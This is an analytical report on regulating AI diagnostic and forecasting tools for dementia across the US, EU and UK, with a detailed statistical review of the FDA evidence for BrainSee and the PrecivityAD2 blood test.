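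The draft is better on testing with users. FDA distinguishes how well the model performs alone from how well the clinician and model perform together, and says that reader studies typically provide the main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret images. A separate usability test checks whether users understand the output and apply it correctly. But doctors can do well on average in a reader study while giving up many correct diagnoses, and FDA doesn't specifically ask for adoption and resistance rates in the parts of the draft on study design.

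Finally, the company should record which version of the model it tested and explain any difference from the version it sells. This stops the company from adjusting the model after seeing the test results and then quoting those results for the adjusted model without disclosing the change.

### Change plans agreed in advance

Software companies update their products often, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to FDA. In 2022, Congress allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and FDA reviews both together. Fox explains in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance* that changes under such a plan don't trigger new marketing submissions.

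The statute gives FDA the power to authorise these plans, so a company must keep to the plan it agreed. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final but non-binding guidance on how to write one. A plan lists the intended changes, describes how the company will make and test them, and assesses their risks.

Suppose brain-volume software works with three makes of scanner and its developer wants to add a fourth. The plan might allow this if the developer scans 100 new patients on both a supported scanner and the new one, and the hippocampal volumes differ by less than 3% on average. If the difference is 5%, the update falls outside the plan. The developer can't use the same plan to add dementia forecasting, because that would be a new intended use.

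Plans suit changes whose effects a developer can predict and test. They are harder to write for a product built on another company's language model, because the developer may not know in advance what the supplier will change, or when. The developer could still specify a fixed set of test cases that every new version must pass. But the *KlinikeBench* results show that an update can improve one skill and weaken another, so the tests would have to cover both skills.

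### Medical device law in the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied directly in every EU country since May 2021. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on blood and other samples, has done so since May 2022. Older products have longer to comply, until the end of 2028 for most software under the MDR and up to the end of 2029 for some diagnostic tests. Software that combines a scan with blood results could fall under either regulation, depending, according to non-binding EU guidance, on which kind of data mainly determines the result.

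The MDR's Rule 11 sets the class of most diagnostic software. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Dementia software that only suggests who should have an amyloid scan probably belongs in IIa. If doctors were meant to start antibody infusions on its result alone, the risk of brain bleeding would be a strong argument for a higher class.

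For a device in class IIa or higher, a company needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices. The company must carry out a clinical evaluation, and under Article 61 it must specify and justify how much clinical evidence the device needs. The MDR doesn't state how many hospitals should take part or whether they must be different from those that supplied data to develop the model, so the company and the notified body have a lot of discretion.

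The IVDR is a little more concrete. It sorts tests into classes A to D and requires evidence that the thing measured is associated with the disease, that the test measures it correctly, and that the results match patients' actual condition. Its list of clinical performance measures includes sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values. A company that reported predictive values from ADNI would still have to explain what they mean at the disease prevalence found in an ordinary clinic.

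### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. Diagnostic software is high-risk if it uses AI and device law requires a notified body to assess it, so under Rule 11 most dementia models will count. The main duties on evidence are in four articles:

- Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Companies must look for biases and take account of the geographical and clinical setting.
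- Article 13 requires instructions that give the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse its output.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires the company to enable the people who oversee the system to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty requires an experiment to test how doctors respond when the system gives wrong answers. Awareness is also a weak standard, given that Qazi's physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

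These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists medical devices under the 2028 date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the date of 2 December 2027 that appears in many summaries is for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education.

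Lawmakers postponed the duties so that technical standards would be ready first, according to the European Parliament's summary. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the ways AI becomes high-risk. This probably makes little difference to diagnostic software, which is itself a medical device, not a component of one.

Another amendment may help developers test for bias. They need data on ethnicity to compare results across ethnic groups, but EU privacy law protects such data especially strictly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias.

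The duties could still be reduced before 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists a new relief mechanism for particular sectors, and in December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Supporters of such changes argue that manufacturers shouldn't have to prove the same thing under two laws. But the changes could also remove some duties, because the MDR addresses automation bias and results by patient group less clearly than the AI Act does.

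### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates AI devices as software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, according to the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. (Northern Ireland follows EU device law.) The 2002 regulations come from older European rules, under which much diagnostic software is in class I and companies declare their own compliance. The same dementia-forecasting software might therefore need assessment by a notified body in France but only registration in England.

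The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body that advises the government, has criticised this arrangement. According to HTN, a health technology news site, the commission thinks many AI products are self-declared as class I, so little is known about their risks and benefits. It wants better classification, staged routes to market and stronger enforcement. The commission's recommendations have no legal force. Its final report was published on 10 September 2026, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

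There seems to be support for change. In the commission's call for evidence, which had 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient (HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)). People who answer such calls often have complaints, so this figure doesn't measure opinion across the health service. The MHRA has also tested possible rules with developers in its AI Airlock programme. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) recommends guidance on change plans, intended purpose and how to evaluate AI used in laboratory diagnostics.

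### Which regimes ask for the four kinds of evidence?

The table compares the general rules. "Implied" means a reviewer could reasonably demand the evidence under a broader duty, such as proving that the device works for its intended patients.

| Rules | Binding? | External validation | Calibration | Subgroup results | Testing with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Yes | Implied | Omitted | Implied | Implied |
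| FDA draft on AI devices | No | Explicit | Explicit but optional, for forecasts | Explicit | Explicit |
| FDA guidance on exempt software | No | Implied | Omitted | Explicit, as disclosure to doctors | Explicit in some cases |
| EU device and diagnostic law | Yes | Implied | Implied at most | Implied | Implied |
| EU AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | Yes | Implied | Omitted | Explicit when appropriate | Implied |
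| UK 2002 regulations | Yes | Implied | Omitted | Implied | Implied |

Special controls can make any of these demands binding in the United States, but only for one type of device.

None of the binding laws explicitly requires a test on patients from a new source. The AI Act comes closest, but a developer could meet its requirement for representative data by testing on a random fifth of the development data, if those data were representative. Such a test would not show how well the model performs with a new hospital's scanners and practices.

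Calibration is the most neglected of the four. A company could declare AUC as its model's accuracy and comply with the letter of several of these rules, even if the model's probabilities were as wrong as Model B's in the invented clinic. A good reviewer would object that a probability four times too high is not accurate, but only if they thought to check.

Vague laws are arguably an advantage here because methods change quickly. A 2017 statute that prescribed how to test a neural network would probably be wrong about language models. But vague laws also make it hard for small companies to tell what evidence is enough, and two notified bodies may expect different things. Specific guidance seems the better compromise, but unfortunately FDA's draft was still unfinished almost two years after it appeared.

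### Duties after release

All three jurisdictions require companies to collect complaints, report serious incidents and correct dangerous products. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The EU usually allows 15 days, and less for deaths. Great Britain introduced similar duties in June 2025.

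EU law also requires companies to actively look for problems. Under the MDR they must keep updating the clinical evaluation with data from use, and makers of class IIa devices must produce a safety report at least every two years. From 2028 the AI Act will require a plan for monitoring performance over the system's lifetime.

Incident reports, which work well for a pump that stops, work badly for a wrong forecast of dementia. It may take three years for the forecast to prove wrong, and by then nobody may connect the mistake to the software. If the doctor agreed with the software, the record will show only the doctor's diagnosis. A gradual drift in the model's performance is even harder to see from individual reports. To detect it, a hospital would need to compare the model's answers regularly with amyloid scans or later diagnoses, but US law has no general rule requiring manufacturers to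 do this. In its draft, FDA recommends that the label describe monitoring tools if safe use depends on monitoring by the user.

### Where general chatbots fall between the rules

A company that builds a dementia tool from a language model and sells it for diagnosis is a device manufacturer, unless the tool meets the decision-support criteria. AD-CARE would not meet them if sold in the United States, because its tools analyse MRI scans. A system that reads only notes might, but the fourth criterion requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for the recommendation. This is a problem for any language model, because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its recommendation, even if it quotes the notes accurately.

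The maker of a general chatbot, by contrast, offers it for almost everything and usually tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis. A doctor who consults it anyway is practising medicine, which FDA doesn't regulate. Neither the maker nor the doctor has to validate the chatbot for dementia, because the maker has made no medical claim and the doctor isn't a manufacturer. The doctor remains responsible for the patient's care but usually has no way to measure the chatbot's error rate.

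In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A month earlier, the FDA had published a discussion paper to gather comments on how to regulate such devices. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the paper covers any device in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. This definition applies only to devices, so it excludes chatbots with no medical purpose.

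In the paper's approach, as Lenz (2026) describes it in *Regulating a Moving Target*, FDA would judge risk by what the AI does, from giving information to acting alone, and by the consequences of a wrong output. Testing would resemble a doctor's training. The AI would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety, then be tested on real patients' data, perhaps running silently in a clinic while clinicians check its answers. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

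Lenz objects that the paper never explains how a developer should set the targets a generative device must meet, although everything else depends on them. Lenz also doubts the proposed exchange, since FDA has rarely accepted it. The exchange would be especially risky for dementia forecasts, because monitoring would take years to reveal their errors.

Developers can't treat FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a rule. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set expectations for evidence. It also leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and draft guidance on generative AI is among FDA's priorities for the following year.

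The paper also raises the idea of a master file, in which the maker of a general language model would give FDA information that device companies could refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so each device company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. The file might at least help hospitals find out what changed between two versions of a hosted model, which they can't do themselves.

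Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers, not doctors, responsible for generative AI devices, because they say developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is reasonable for a product sold for diagnosis. It wouldn't help a doctor who uses a general chatbot, unless regulators first decide that widespread medical use makes the chatbot a device despite its maker's disclaimer. The argument for doing so is that makers know doctors use their products this way, but the same reasoning could make a search engine or a textbook a device too.

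The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, cover matters such as documentation and copyright, not whether a model can diagnose dementia. However, under the AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. Once those duties apply, a hospital that officially set up a general chatbot to diagnose patients might have to meet them. If a doctor opened the same chatbot in a browser, no one would be responsible for validating it.

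## What evidence has the US regulator accepted?

FDA applies these broad rules one product at a time. Summaries of the evidence are public for some products, including two models for Alzheimer's disease. BrainSee, from the Californian company Darmiyan, forecasts dementia from a brain scan and cognitive scores. PrecivityAD2, from C2N Diagnostics in St. Louis, uses a blood sample to estimate whether a patient has amyloid in the brain. FDA let both onto the market with almost no data on how well they work in patients who aren't White. For BrainSee, it also had no study of whether doctors make better forecasts with the software.

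### What BrainSee's score means

FDA granted BrainSee De Novo status in January 2024. The evidence is in FDA's decision summary, *De Novo Classification Request for BrainSee*, which Innolitics has put online in full. The software is for patients aged 55 to 95 with amnestic MCI. A doctor uploads a standard MRI scan and enters the patient's age, sex, MMSE score and Clinical Dementia Rating "sum of boxes", which adds up ratings of memory, judgement and daily functioning. BrainSee measures brain tissue volumes on the scan and returns a score from 0 to 100.

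The score reflects how closely the patient resembles two groups of earlier patients with amnestic MCI, those who developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years and those who didn't. It is not a probability. A score above 50 means the patient is more like the first group, and a score near 50 means the patient resembles both.

A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean that a patient has an 80% chance of dementia, and the FDA's summary has no table for converting scores into probabilities. Doctors also can't tell from the published results how much worse a score of 95 is than a score of 55, because the validation study only counted scores as above or below 50.

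News coverage blurs the difference between a risk score and a probability. Shapiro's *BrainSee test is now FDA-approved to predict Alzheimer’s dementia* describes a score that predicts the likelihood of dementia, with higher scores indicating higher risk. That is probably true, but a patient could easily read a score of 80 out of 100 as an 80% chance of dementia.

### The validation study

Darmiyan tested BrainSee on past data from 198 patients at 27 North American sites. Panels of clinicians had diagnosed the patients at each visit, and three physicians confirmed who had developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years.

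| | Developed Alzheimer's dementia | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 50 | 86 | 3 | 89 |
| Score below 50 | 32 | 77 | 109 |
| Total | 118 | 80 | 198 |

Sensitivity was 72.9% (95% confidence interval 64.9% to 80.9%) and specificity was 96.3% (92.1% to 100%). Both were above the goal of 70%, but the lower confidence limit for sensitivity was not, so the study didn't rule out a true sensitivity of 66%, for example. To get that limit above 70%, BrainSee would have had to identify about 92 of the 118 people who developed dementia, instead of 86. If sensitivity had stayed at 72.9%, the study would have needed about 900 people who developed dementia.

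FDA accepted the shortfall because patients with a false negative would probably continue to have check-ups for their MCI. It also noted that Darmiyan had tuned the software to avoid false positives, which lowered its sensitivity.

The first reason holds only if doctors don't let a low score affect how they follow up a patient. A doctor who sees a score of 20 may well schedule the next visit in two years instead of six months. The FDA lists "overreliance on device output for follow-up" among the risks. According to Shapiro, Darmiyan also hopes the software will spare lower-risk patients costly and invasive tests. That would mean acting on low scores, which were wrong for 32 of 109 patients in the study.

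High scores were much more reliable. BrainSee also did more than reflect the patients' ages. Dementia was more common in the older patients, but a rule that forecast it for everyone aged 75 or over would have been right for only about 62% of the 198 patients, compared with 82% for BrainSee.

A more demanding test would compare BrainSee with the cognitive scores alone. The Clinical Dementia Rating already measures how close a person is to dementia, so it may account for much of BrainSee's accuracy. FDA reports no such comparison, so this study doesn't show how much the MRI analysis adds. FDA also reports no comparison with doctors' own forecasts.

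The study also used a clinical diagnosis as its reference standard, without amyloid scans or autopsies. Darmiyan (2025) promotes BrainSee as a way to predict which patients with amyloid will get worse, because roughly 40% of those with amnestic MCI and amyloid remain stable or improve for at least five years. Such a prediction would be very useful before starting an anti-amyloid drug. But FDA's summary has no separate results for people with amyloid, and the ABIDE model, for example, ranked patients less well within that group.

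### The 209 patients without an outcome

Another 209 patients met the study's selection criteria but weren't in the analysis, because researchers couldn't determine their outcome. Most hadn't completed five years of follow-up. Some had joined their study too late, and others had withdrawn, missed visits or lost touch.

A patient who develops dementia in year two has a known outcome at that point, but a patient can be classed as stable only after the full five years of follow-up. Patients who leave early are therefore more likely to be missing from the stable group.

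Suppose 100 people join a study, and 40 of them will develop dementia at a steady rate over five years. Half leave after two years, for reasons unrelated to their memory. The analysis includes the eight of them who have developed dementia by then but excludes the other 42. Of the 50 who remain in the study, 20 develop dementia and 30 don't. The analysis now has 28 people with dementia and 30 without, a rate of 48% instead of 40%.

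In the BrainSee study, 118 of the 198 patients (60%) developed Alzheimer's dementia. If none of the other 209 did so within five years, the rate among all 407 would be 29%. Some of them probably did, so the true rate is likely between 29% and 60%.

Excluding patients with unknown outcomes may also have made the task easier. People who get worse in the first year or two are the most likely to have a known outcome, and they may already have been close to dementia when they were scanned. People who complete five years of visits without dementia may be unusually healthy. Borderline cases were probably more common among the excluded patients, which would make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The size of this effect is unknown.

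Darmiyan could have included many of these patients in its analysis by using survival methods, such as the Cox regression behind the Amsterdam model, which count each person for as long as researchers followed them. A patient who was stable for three years and then moved away still provides three years of information. FDA's 2025 draft guidance mentions survival analysis for devices that make forecasts, but FDA had authorised BrainSee a year earlier.

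Relying on old data is defensible because a new study would have taken at least five years, by which time the software might have been obsolete. The study also excluded people with strokes, Parkinson's disease, serious head injuries or poor-quality scans, which is reasonable if doctors don't use BrainSee on such patients. The label warns doctors not to use it on patients with certain other conditions. But strokes are common at this age, so the software may be unsuitable for many patients at a memory clinic.

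### BrainSee's predictive values in an ordinary clinic

In the study, 97% of high scores and 71% of low scores were correct. Both figures depend on the rate of dementia, which was 60% in the study. The table shows what the results would be for 1,000 patients at lower rates if BrainSee's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

| Share who develop Alzheimer's dementia | 60%, as in the study | 30% | 15% |
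|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 434 | 219 | 109 |
| Wrongly flagged | 15 | 26 | 32 |
| PPV | 97% | 89% | 77% |
| NPV | 71% | 89% | 95% |

The 30% column is close to what the rate would be if none of the 209 missing patients had developed dementia. A rate of 15% is low for five years but not absurd. The Alzheimer's Association cites community research in which about 15% of people with MCI developed dementia after two years, and 17% of patients did during the MEMENTO study.

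A high score is still informative at these rates. At a 15% rate, a patient with a high score would have a 77% chance of dementia, about five times the chance before testing. But almost one in four high scores would be wrong, compared with one in 30 in the study. If the true specificity were 92.1%, the lower confidence limit, the PPV would fall to 80% at a 30% rate and 62% at a 15% rate.

If 30% of a clinic's patients develop dementia, about one in nine patients with a low score would still develop it. A doctor therefore needs to know the clinic's own rate before reassuring a patient, but few clinics know theirs.

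### Why the advertised accuracy is higher

Shapiro reports that BrainSee was 91% accurate in 107 people with amnestic MCI. MedTech Innovator's *BrainSee Enterprise Software Is Reliable, Accurate for Alzheimer’s Disease Detection* gives the same figure and credits it to a summary that the American Society of Neuroradiology published. FDA's table implies an accuracy of 82%, or (86 + 77) ÷ 198. The gap of almost nine points is slightly larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size.

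The 107 people came from a separate study. According to Medical Device Network, outside investigators at six institutions, including Stanford University and Washington University, tested BrainSee on ordinary clinical scans. Independent testing on clinical data strengthens the evidence.

But a higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that BrainSee performed better. Its specificity is much higher than its sensitivity, so its accuracy rises when fewer patients develop dementia. With the sensitivity and specificity in FDA's table, BrainSee would be 91% accurate in a group where about 22% of people developed dementia. In the same group, forecasting no dementia for everyone would be 78% accurate. Neither Shapiro nor Medical Device Network reports how many of the 107 developed dementia, so readers can't tell whether a lower rate of dementia explains the higher accuracy.

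Both also mention an earlier analysis of 411 people with similar results. That analysis included three types of MRI scan, according to BioSpace's *The First Virtual Microscope of the Human Brain*. The version the FDA authorised uses only one of them, so the earlier results may not apply to it.

According to the publicity for the 107-person study, another 84 patients had two MRI scans on the same day, and their two BrainSee scores had a correlation of 99.5%. This suggests that the scores are consistent, but they also depend on age, sex and cognitive tests, which presumably stayed the same for both scans and would have raised the correlation. A doctor would also want to know how many of the 84 patients crossed the cutoff of 50 between scans.

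### How doctors understand and use the score

The FDA required a usability test in which 15 doctors, all trained in the care of adults with cognitive impairment, worked through realistic tasks with the software. Most completed all eight critical tasks, but there were three errors in which a doctor misunderstood either the score or which patients it was for. If each error was made by a different doctor, one in five of the doctors made such an error.

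Three errors in 120 attempted tasks may be more serious than they sound, because they were errors of understanding and the doctors may have known more about MCI than many future users. Darmiyan emphasises that any licensed physician can prescribe BrainSee, including those in primary care.

The usability assessment didn't examine what doctors do when the score is wrong. FDA's other measure against over-reliance is the label, which states that doctors shouldn't base decisions on BrainSee alone. Together, these are weak protection, given that many of the trained physicians in Qazi's trial followed planted errors. A reader study could have measured how often a wrong score made doctors abandon a correct forecast, and Darmiyan already had the 198 cases needed for one.

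Patients may also rely on the result too much. BrainSee's label warns that a false negative can falsely reassure patients and their families. Human Longevity, which advertises BrainSee at $500 per analysis, quotes a patient who felt "immediate and profound" relief at a "low-risk score". In the validation study, 29% of patients with a low score developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years.

The publicity also misstates BrainSee's legal status. Shapiro calls it "FDA-approved", and Human Longevity calls it "FDA-cleared". FDA uses "approved" for devices that pass premarket approval, the most demanding route, and "cleared" for those that go through 510(k). BrainSee took neither route. A doctor who sees "approved" may expect stronger evidence than FDA had.

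### The conditions for BrainSee and its successors

FDA's special controls for software that forecasts how MCI will progress are:

- The company must show that the software is accurate and gives reproducible results, using test data that are independent of the development data and representative of patients in ordinary practice.
- It must report objective measures of performance, such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values.
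- It must check the software for faults and hazards, and describe the model and its inputs in detail.
- It must show that the intended users can operate the software and interpret its output correctly.
- The doctors' label must describe the patients in the development and test data, and name groups for whom the software is untested or may work badly. Patients must get an explanation of the result and of the risks if it is wrong.

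These rules are quite specific, but they set no minimum accuracy and don't mention calibration. They require independent test data, but don't explicitly require it to come from new hospitals. The FDA doesn't state in BrainSee's summary whether the 27 sites also supplied data for building the model.

BrainSee only partly meets the requirement for representative data. Of the 198 patients, 178 were White, seven were Black and seven were Asian. Only three of the Black patients developed dementia, too few to estimate sensitivity even roughly. The FDA acknowledged the problem and addressed it by requiring a study to be done after BrainSee went on sale.

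That study has to include Black, Asian, Hispanic and other minority patients, as well as people who have less education, have other illnesses or are seen in community clinics. It also has to follow what happens to patients who get a wrong result, including their treatment and any harm. This follow-up is better than most monitoring because a false positive matters much more if it leads to an unnecessary drug than if a doctor ignores it.

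Darmiyan announced in May 2025, 16 months after the authorisation, that FDA had approved the plan for a seven-year study. No results have appeared. The company is working with existing research cohorts, including ADNI, NACC and OASIS, and plans to collect data from community clinics and hospitals. The cohorts could provide some results early, since many of their participants already have years of follow-up. But their data resemble the data FDA found insufficient, so the data from community patients matter most. Darmiyan will have to wait five years for outcomes from any patients it newly recruits.

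Studies like this often run late. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 21 active orders for device studies in June 2026, and 12 had the status "delayed". That share somewhat overstates how often studies run late, because studies that finish on time leave the active list. BrainSee wasn't listed, but this doesn't prove that its study has stalled, because FDA may have imposed the study under BrainSee's special controls rather than under the law that the database covers.

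In June 2026, BrainSee was still the only product listed on FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this type of software.

### PrecivityAD2 and its two cutoffs

PrecivityAD2 is a simpler model. A laboratory measures two forms of amyloid and two forms of tau in the blood and calculates two ratios. A fixed formula combines the ratios into a score from 0 to 100. C2N developed the formula using amyloid PET results from 583 people with cognitive impairment.

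FDA cleared the blood test on 19 August through the 510(k) route and published C2N's summary of the evidence with its clearance letter (FDA, 2026). The predicate was Lumipulse, a spinal fluid test for amyloid that FDA had already authorised. The blood test is for people aged 40 or over with cognitive symptoms, and doctors experienced in evaluating cognitive impairment are meant to use it alongside a clinical assessment.

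C2N validated the test in 1,142 people from three other cohorts, 52.7% of whom had amyloid. A score above 66.5 is "positive", one below 27.5 is "negative", and anything in between is "likely positive". The reference standard was amyloid PET for 209 people and the Lumipulse spinal fluid test for the other 933.

| Reference standard | People | "Positive" results with amyloid | "Likely positive" results with amyloid | "Negative" results without amyloid |
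|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid PET | 209 | 90.5% | 57.5% | 93.7% |
| Spinal fluid test | 933 | 99.1% | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Both combined | 1,142 | 97.6% | 77.3% | 93.1% |

C2N Diagnostics advertises the combined figures and considers the results similar enough to pool, which is fair for negative results but not for positive ones. Among people without amyloid, 6.2% had a positive blood result when PET was the standard, compared with 0.7% when spinal fluid was. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, and a difference in prevalence can't, because both percentages include only people without amyloid.

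The spinal fluid test may be an easier standard for PrecivityAD2 to match than PET. Both tests measure the ratio of the same two forms of amyloid, so they may misclassify some of the same people. Some people counted as false positives against PET may also have had plaques too sparse for the scan to detect. The cohorts may have differed in other ways too.

The choice of standard affects whether PrecivityAD2 meets the Alzheimer's Association's 90% threshold for replacing a PET scan. If "likely positive" counts as positive, the test has 94% sensitivity and 93% specificity against spinal fluid, and 94% and 79% against PET. It therefore meets the threshold only against spinal fluid, although its result against PET is good enough for triage. If people with a "likely positive" result are left out, the test meets the threshold against both standards.

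FDA's rule for these tests, eCFR's *Alzheimer's disease pathology assessment test* (official text from April 2026), defines them by whether they predict the result of an approved amyloid or tau PET scan. FDA nevertheless accepted a study in which 82% of participants had the spinal fluid test instead.

### Uncertain results and changing cutoffs

Of the people tested, 17.3% received a "likely positive" result. Among those who had PET, this name overstates how likely amyloid was, since 23 of the 40 people with this result (57.5%) had amyloid, compared with 46% of everyone scanned. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance. "Uncertain" would be a better name, and C2N states in its summary that further testing may be appropriate.

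The score can also vary when the laboratory measures the same blood again. C2N simulated 100 repeat measurements for each participant. For people who scored between the two cutoffs, the typical variation (roughly one standard deviation) ranged from 5 to 23 points, depending on the mix of proteins in their blood. The cutoffs are 39 points apart, so a repeat test could put some patients in a different category. Therefore, when a score is close to the lower cutoff, C2N's laboratory measures the tau proteins again and averages the results.

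The cutoffs have changed. Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *PrecivityAD2, Plasma* (2024) describes the earlier version, which was sold without FDA clearance for people aged 55 and over. It had a single cutoff, with scores up to 47 negative and scores from 48 positive. A patient with a score of 40 would have been negative under that version but is "likely positive" under the cleared one. A published study of the test with laboratory cutoffs found 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity against PET (LabMedica's *Blood Test Accurately Detects Brain Amyloid Pathology in Symptomatic Patients*), but those results don't apply to the new cutoffs. In August 2026, C2N was still selling the earlier version and expected to launch the cleared one later that year, so a doctor needs to check which version produced a result.

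### PrecivityAD2's results by group

With "likely positive" counted as positive, sensitivity was 94% and specificity was 90% in both men and women, but the predictive values differed. More of the women had amyloid (60%, compared with 46% of the men), so 91% of negative results were correct in women, compared with 94% in men.

Data on race were missing for 1,098 of the 1,142 participants, and only two of the other 44 were Black. C2N acknowledges that it hasn't fully established how well the test performs across racial groups. This gap is serious because a related test missed many Black participants with amyloid in the study by Cousins and colleagues. The FDA's rule requires companies to document "relevant" demographic characteristics, and it names education and *APOE* status but not race.

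The evidence for younger patients is also limited. C2N Diagnostics announced PrecivityAD2 as the first cleared blood test for people as young as 40, but only 14 participants were in their forties, and two of those had amyloid. The test correctly identified both, but two cases provide very little evidence about its sensitivity at that age.

Kidney disease appears to be less of a problem. All 97 people with chronic kidney disease and a "positive" result had amyloid. PrecivityAD2 divides p-tau217 by the unphosphorylated form of the same protein, a correction that Janelidze and colleagues found reduces the effect of kidney disease.

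### The other cleared blood tests

The FDA had cleared three blood tests for Alzheimer's disease by 21 August 2026, according to Isobel Coleman, head of the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation (NeurologyLive, 2026). The first was a blood version of Lumipulse, which the FDA cleared in May 2025 after an eight-month review. It uses the ratio of p-tau217 to Aβ42, which performed best in the comparison by Cousins and colleagues.

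Another is Roche's Elecsys pTau181, which is meant to help primary care doctors rule out Alzheimer's pathology. Roche gives its NPV as 97.9%, compared with 93.1% for PrecivityAD2. Doctors can't use these two advertised figures to decide which test is better at ruling out amyloid, because NPV depends on how common amyloid is among the people tested. More than half of the people in C2N's study of PrecivityAD2 had amyloid. If only 20% had it, and the test otherwise performed the same, its NPV would be about 98%.

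FDA's rule requires the label of every blood test of this type to state that its safety and effectiveness for predicting dementia have not been established, so a blood test can't replace a forecast like BrainSee's.

### Brain-scan software cleared in two months

Software that only processes or measures a scan can reach the market much faster than software that makes a forecast, such as BrainSee. FDA received the application for BrainSee in September 2022 and took about 16 months to grant it. GBrain MRI, from the Texas company Galileo CDS, went through 510(k) review in 57 days, between February and April 2025 (FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database). FDA classifies GBrain MRI as "automated radiological image processing software".

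The difference in speed is reasonable if doctors use the products as intended. A company can check a brain measurement against an expert's tracing within weeks, but it needs five years of follow-up to check a five-year forecast. But in a memory clinic, a doctor may read a report of a shrunken hippocampus and tell the patient to expect dementia. The doctor is then forecasting from the scan, as BrainSee does, but without a validation study like Darmiyan's to show how often such forecasts are right.
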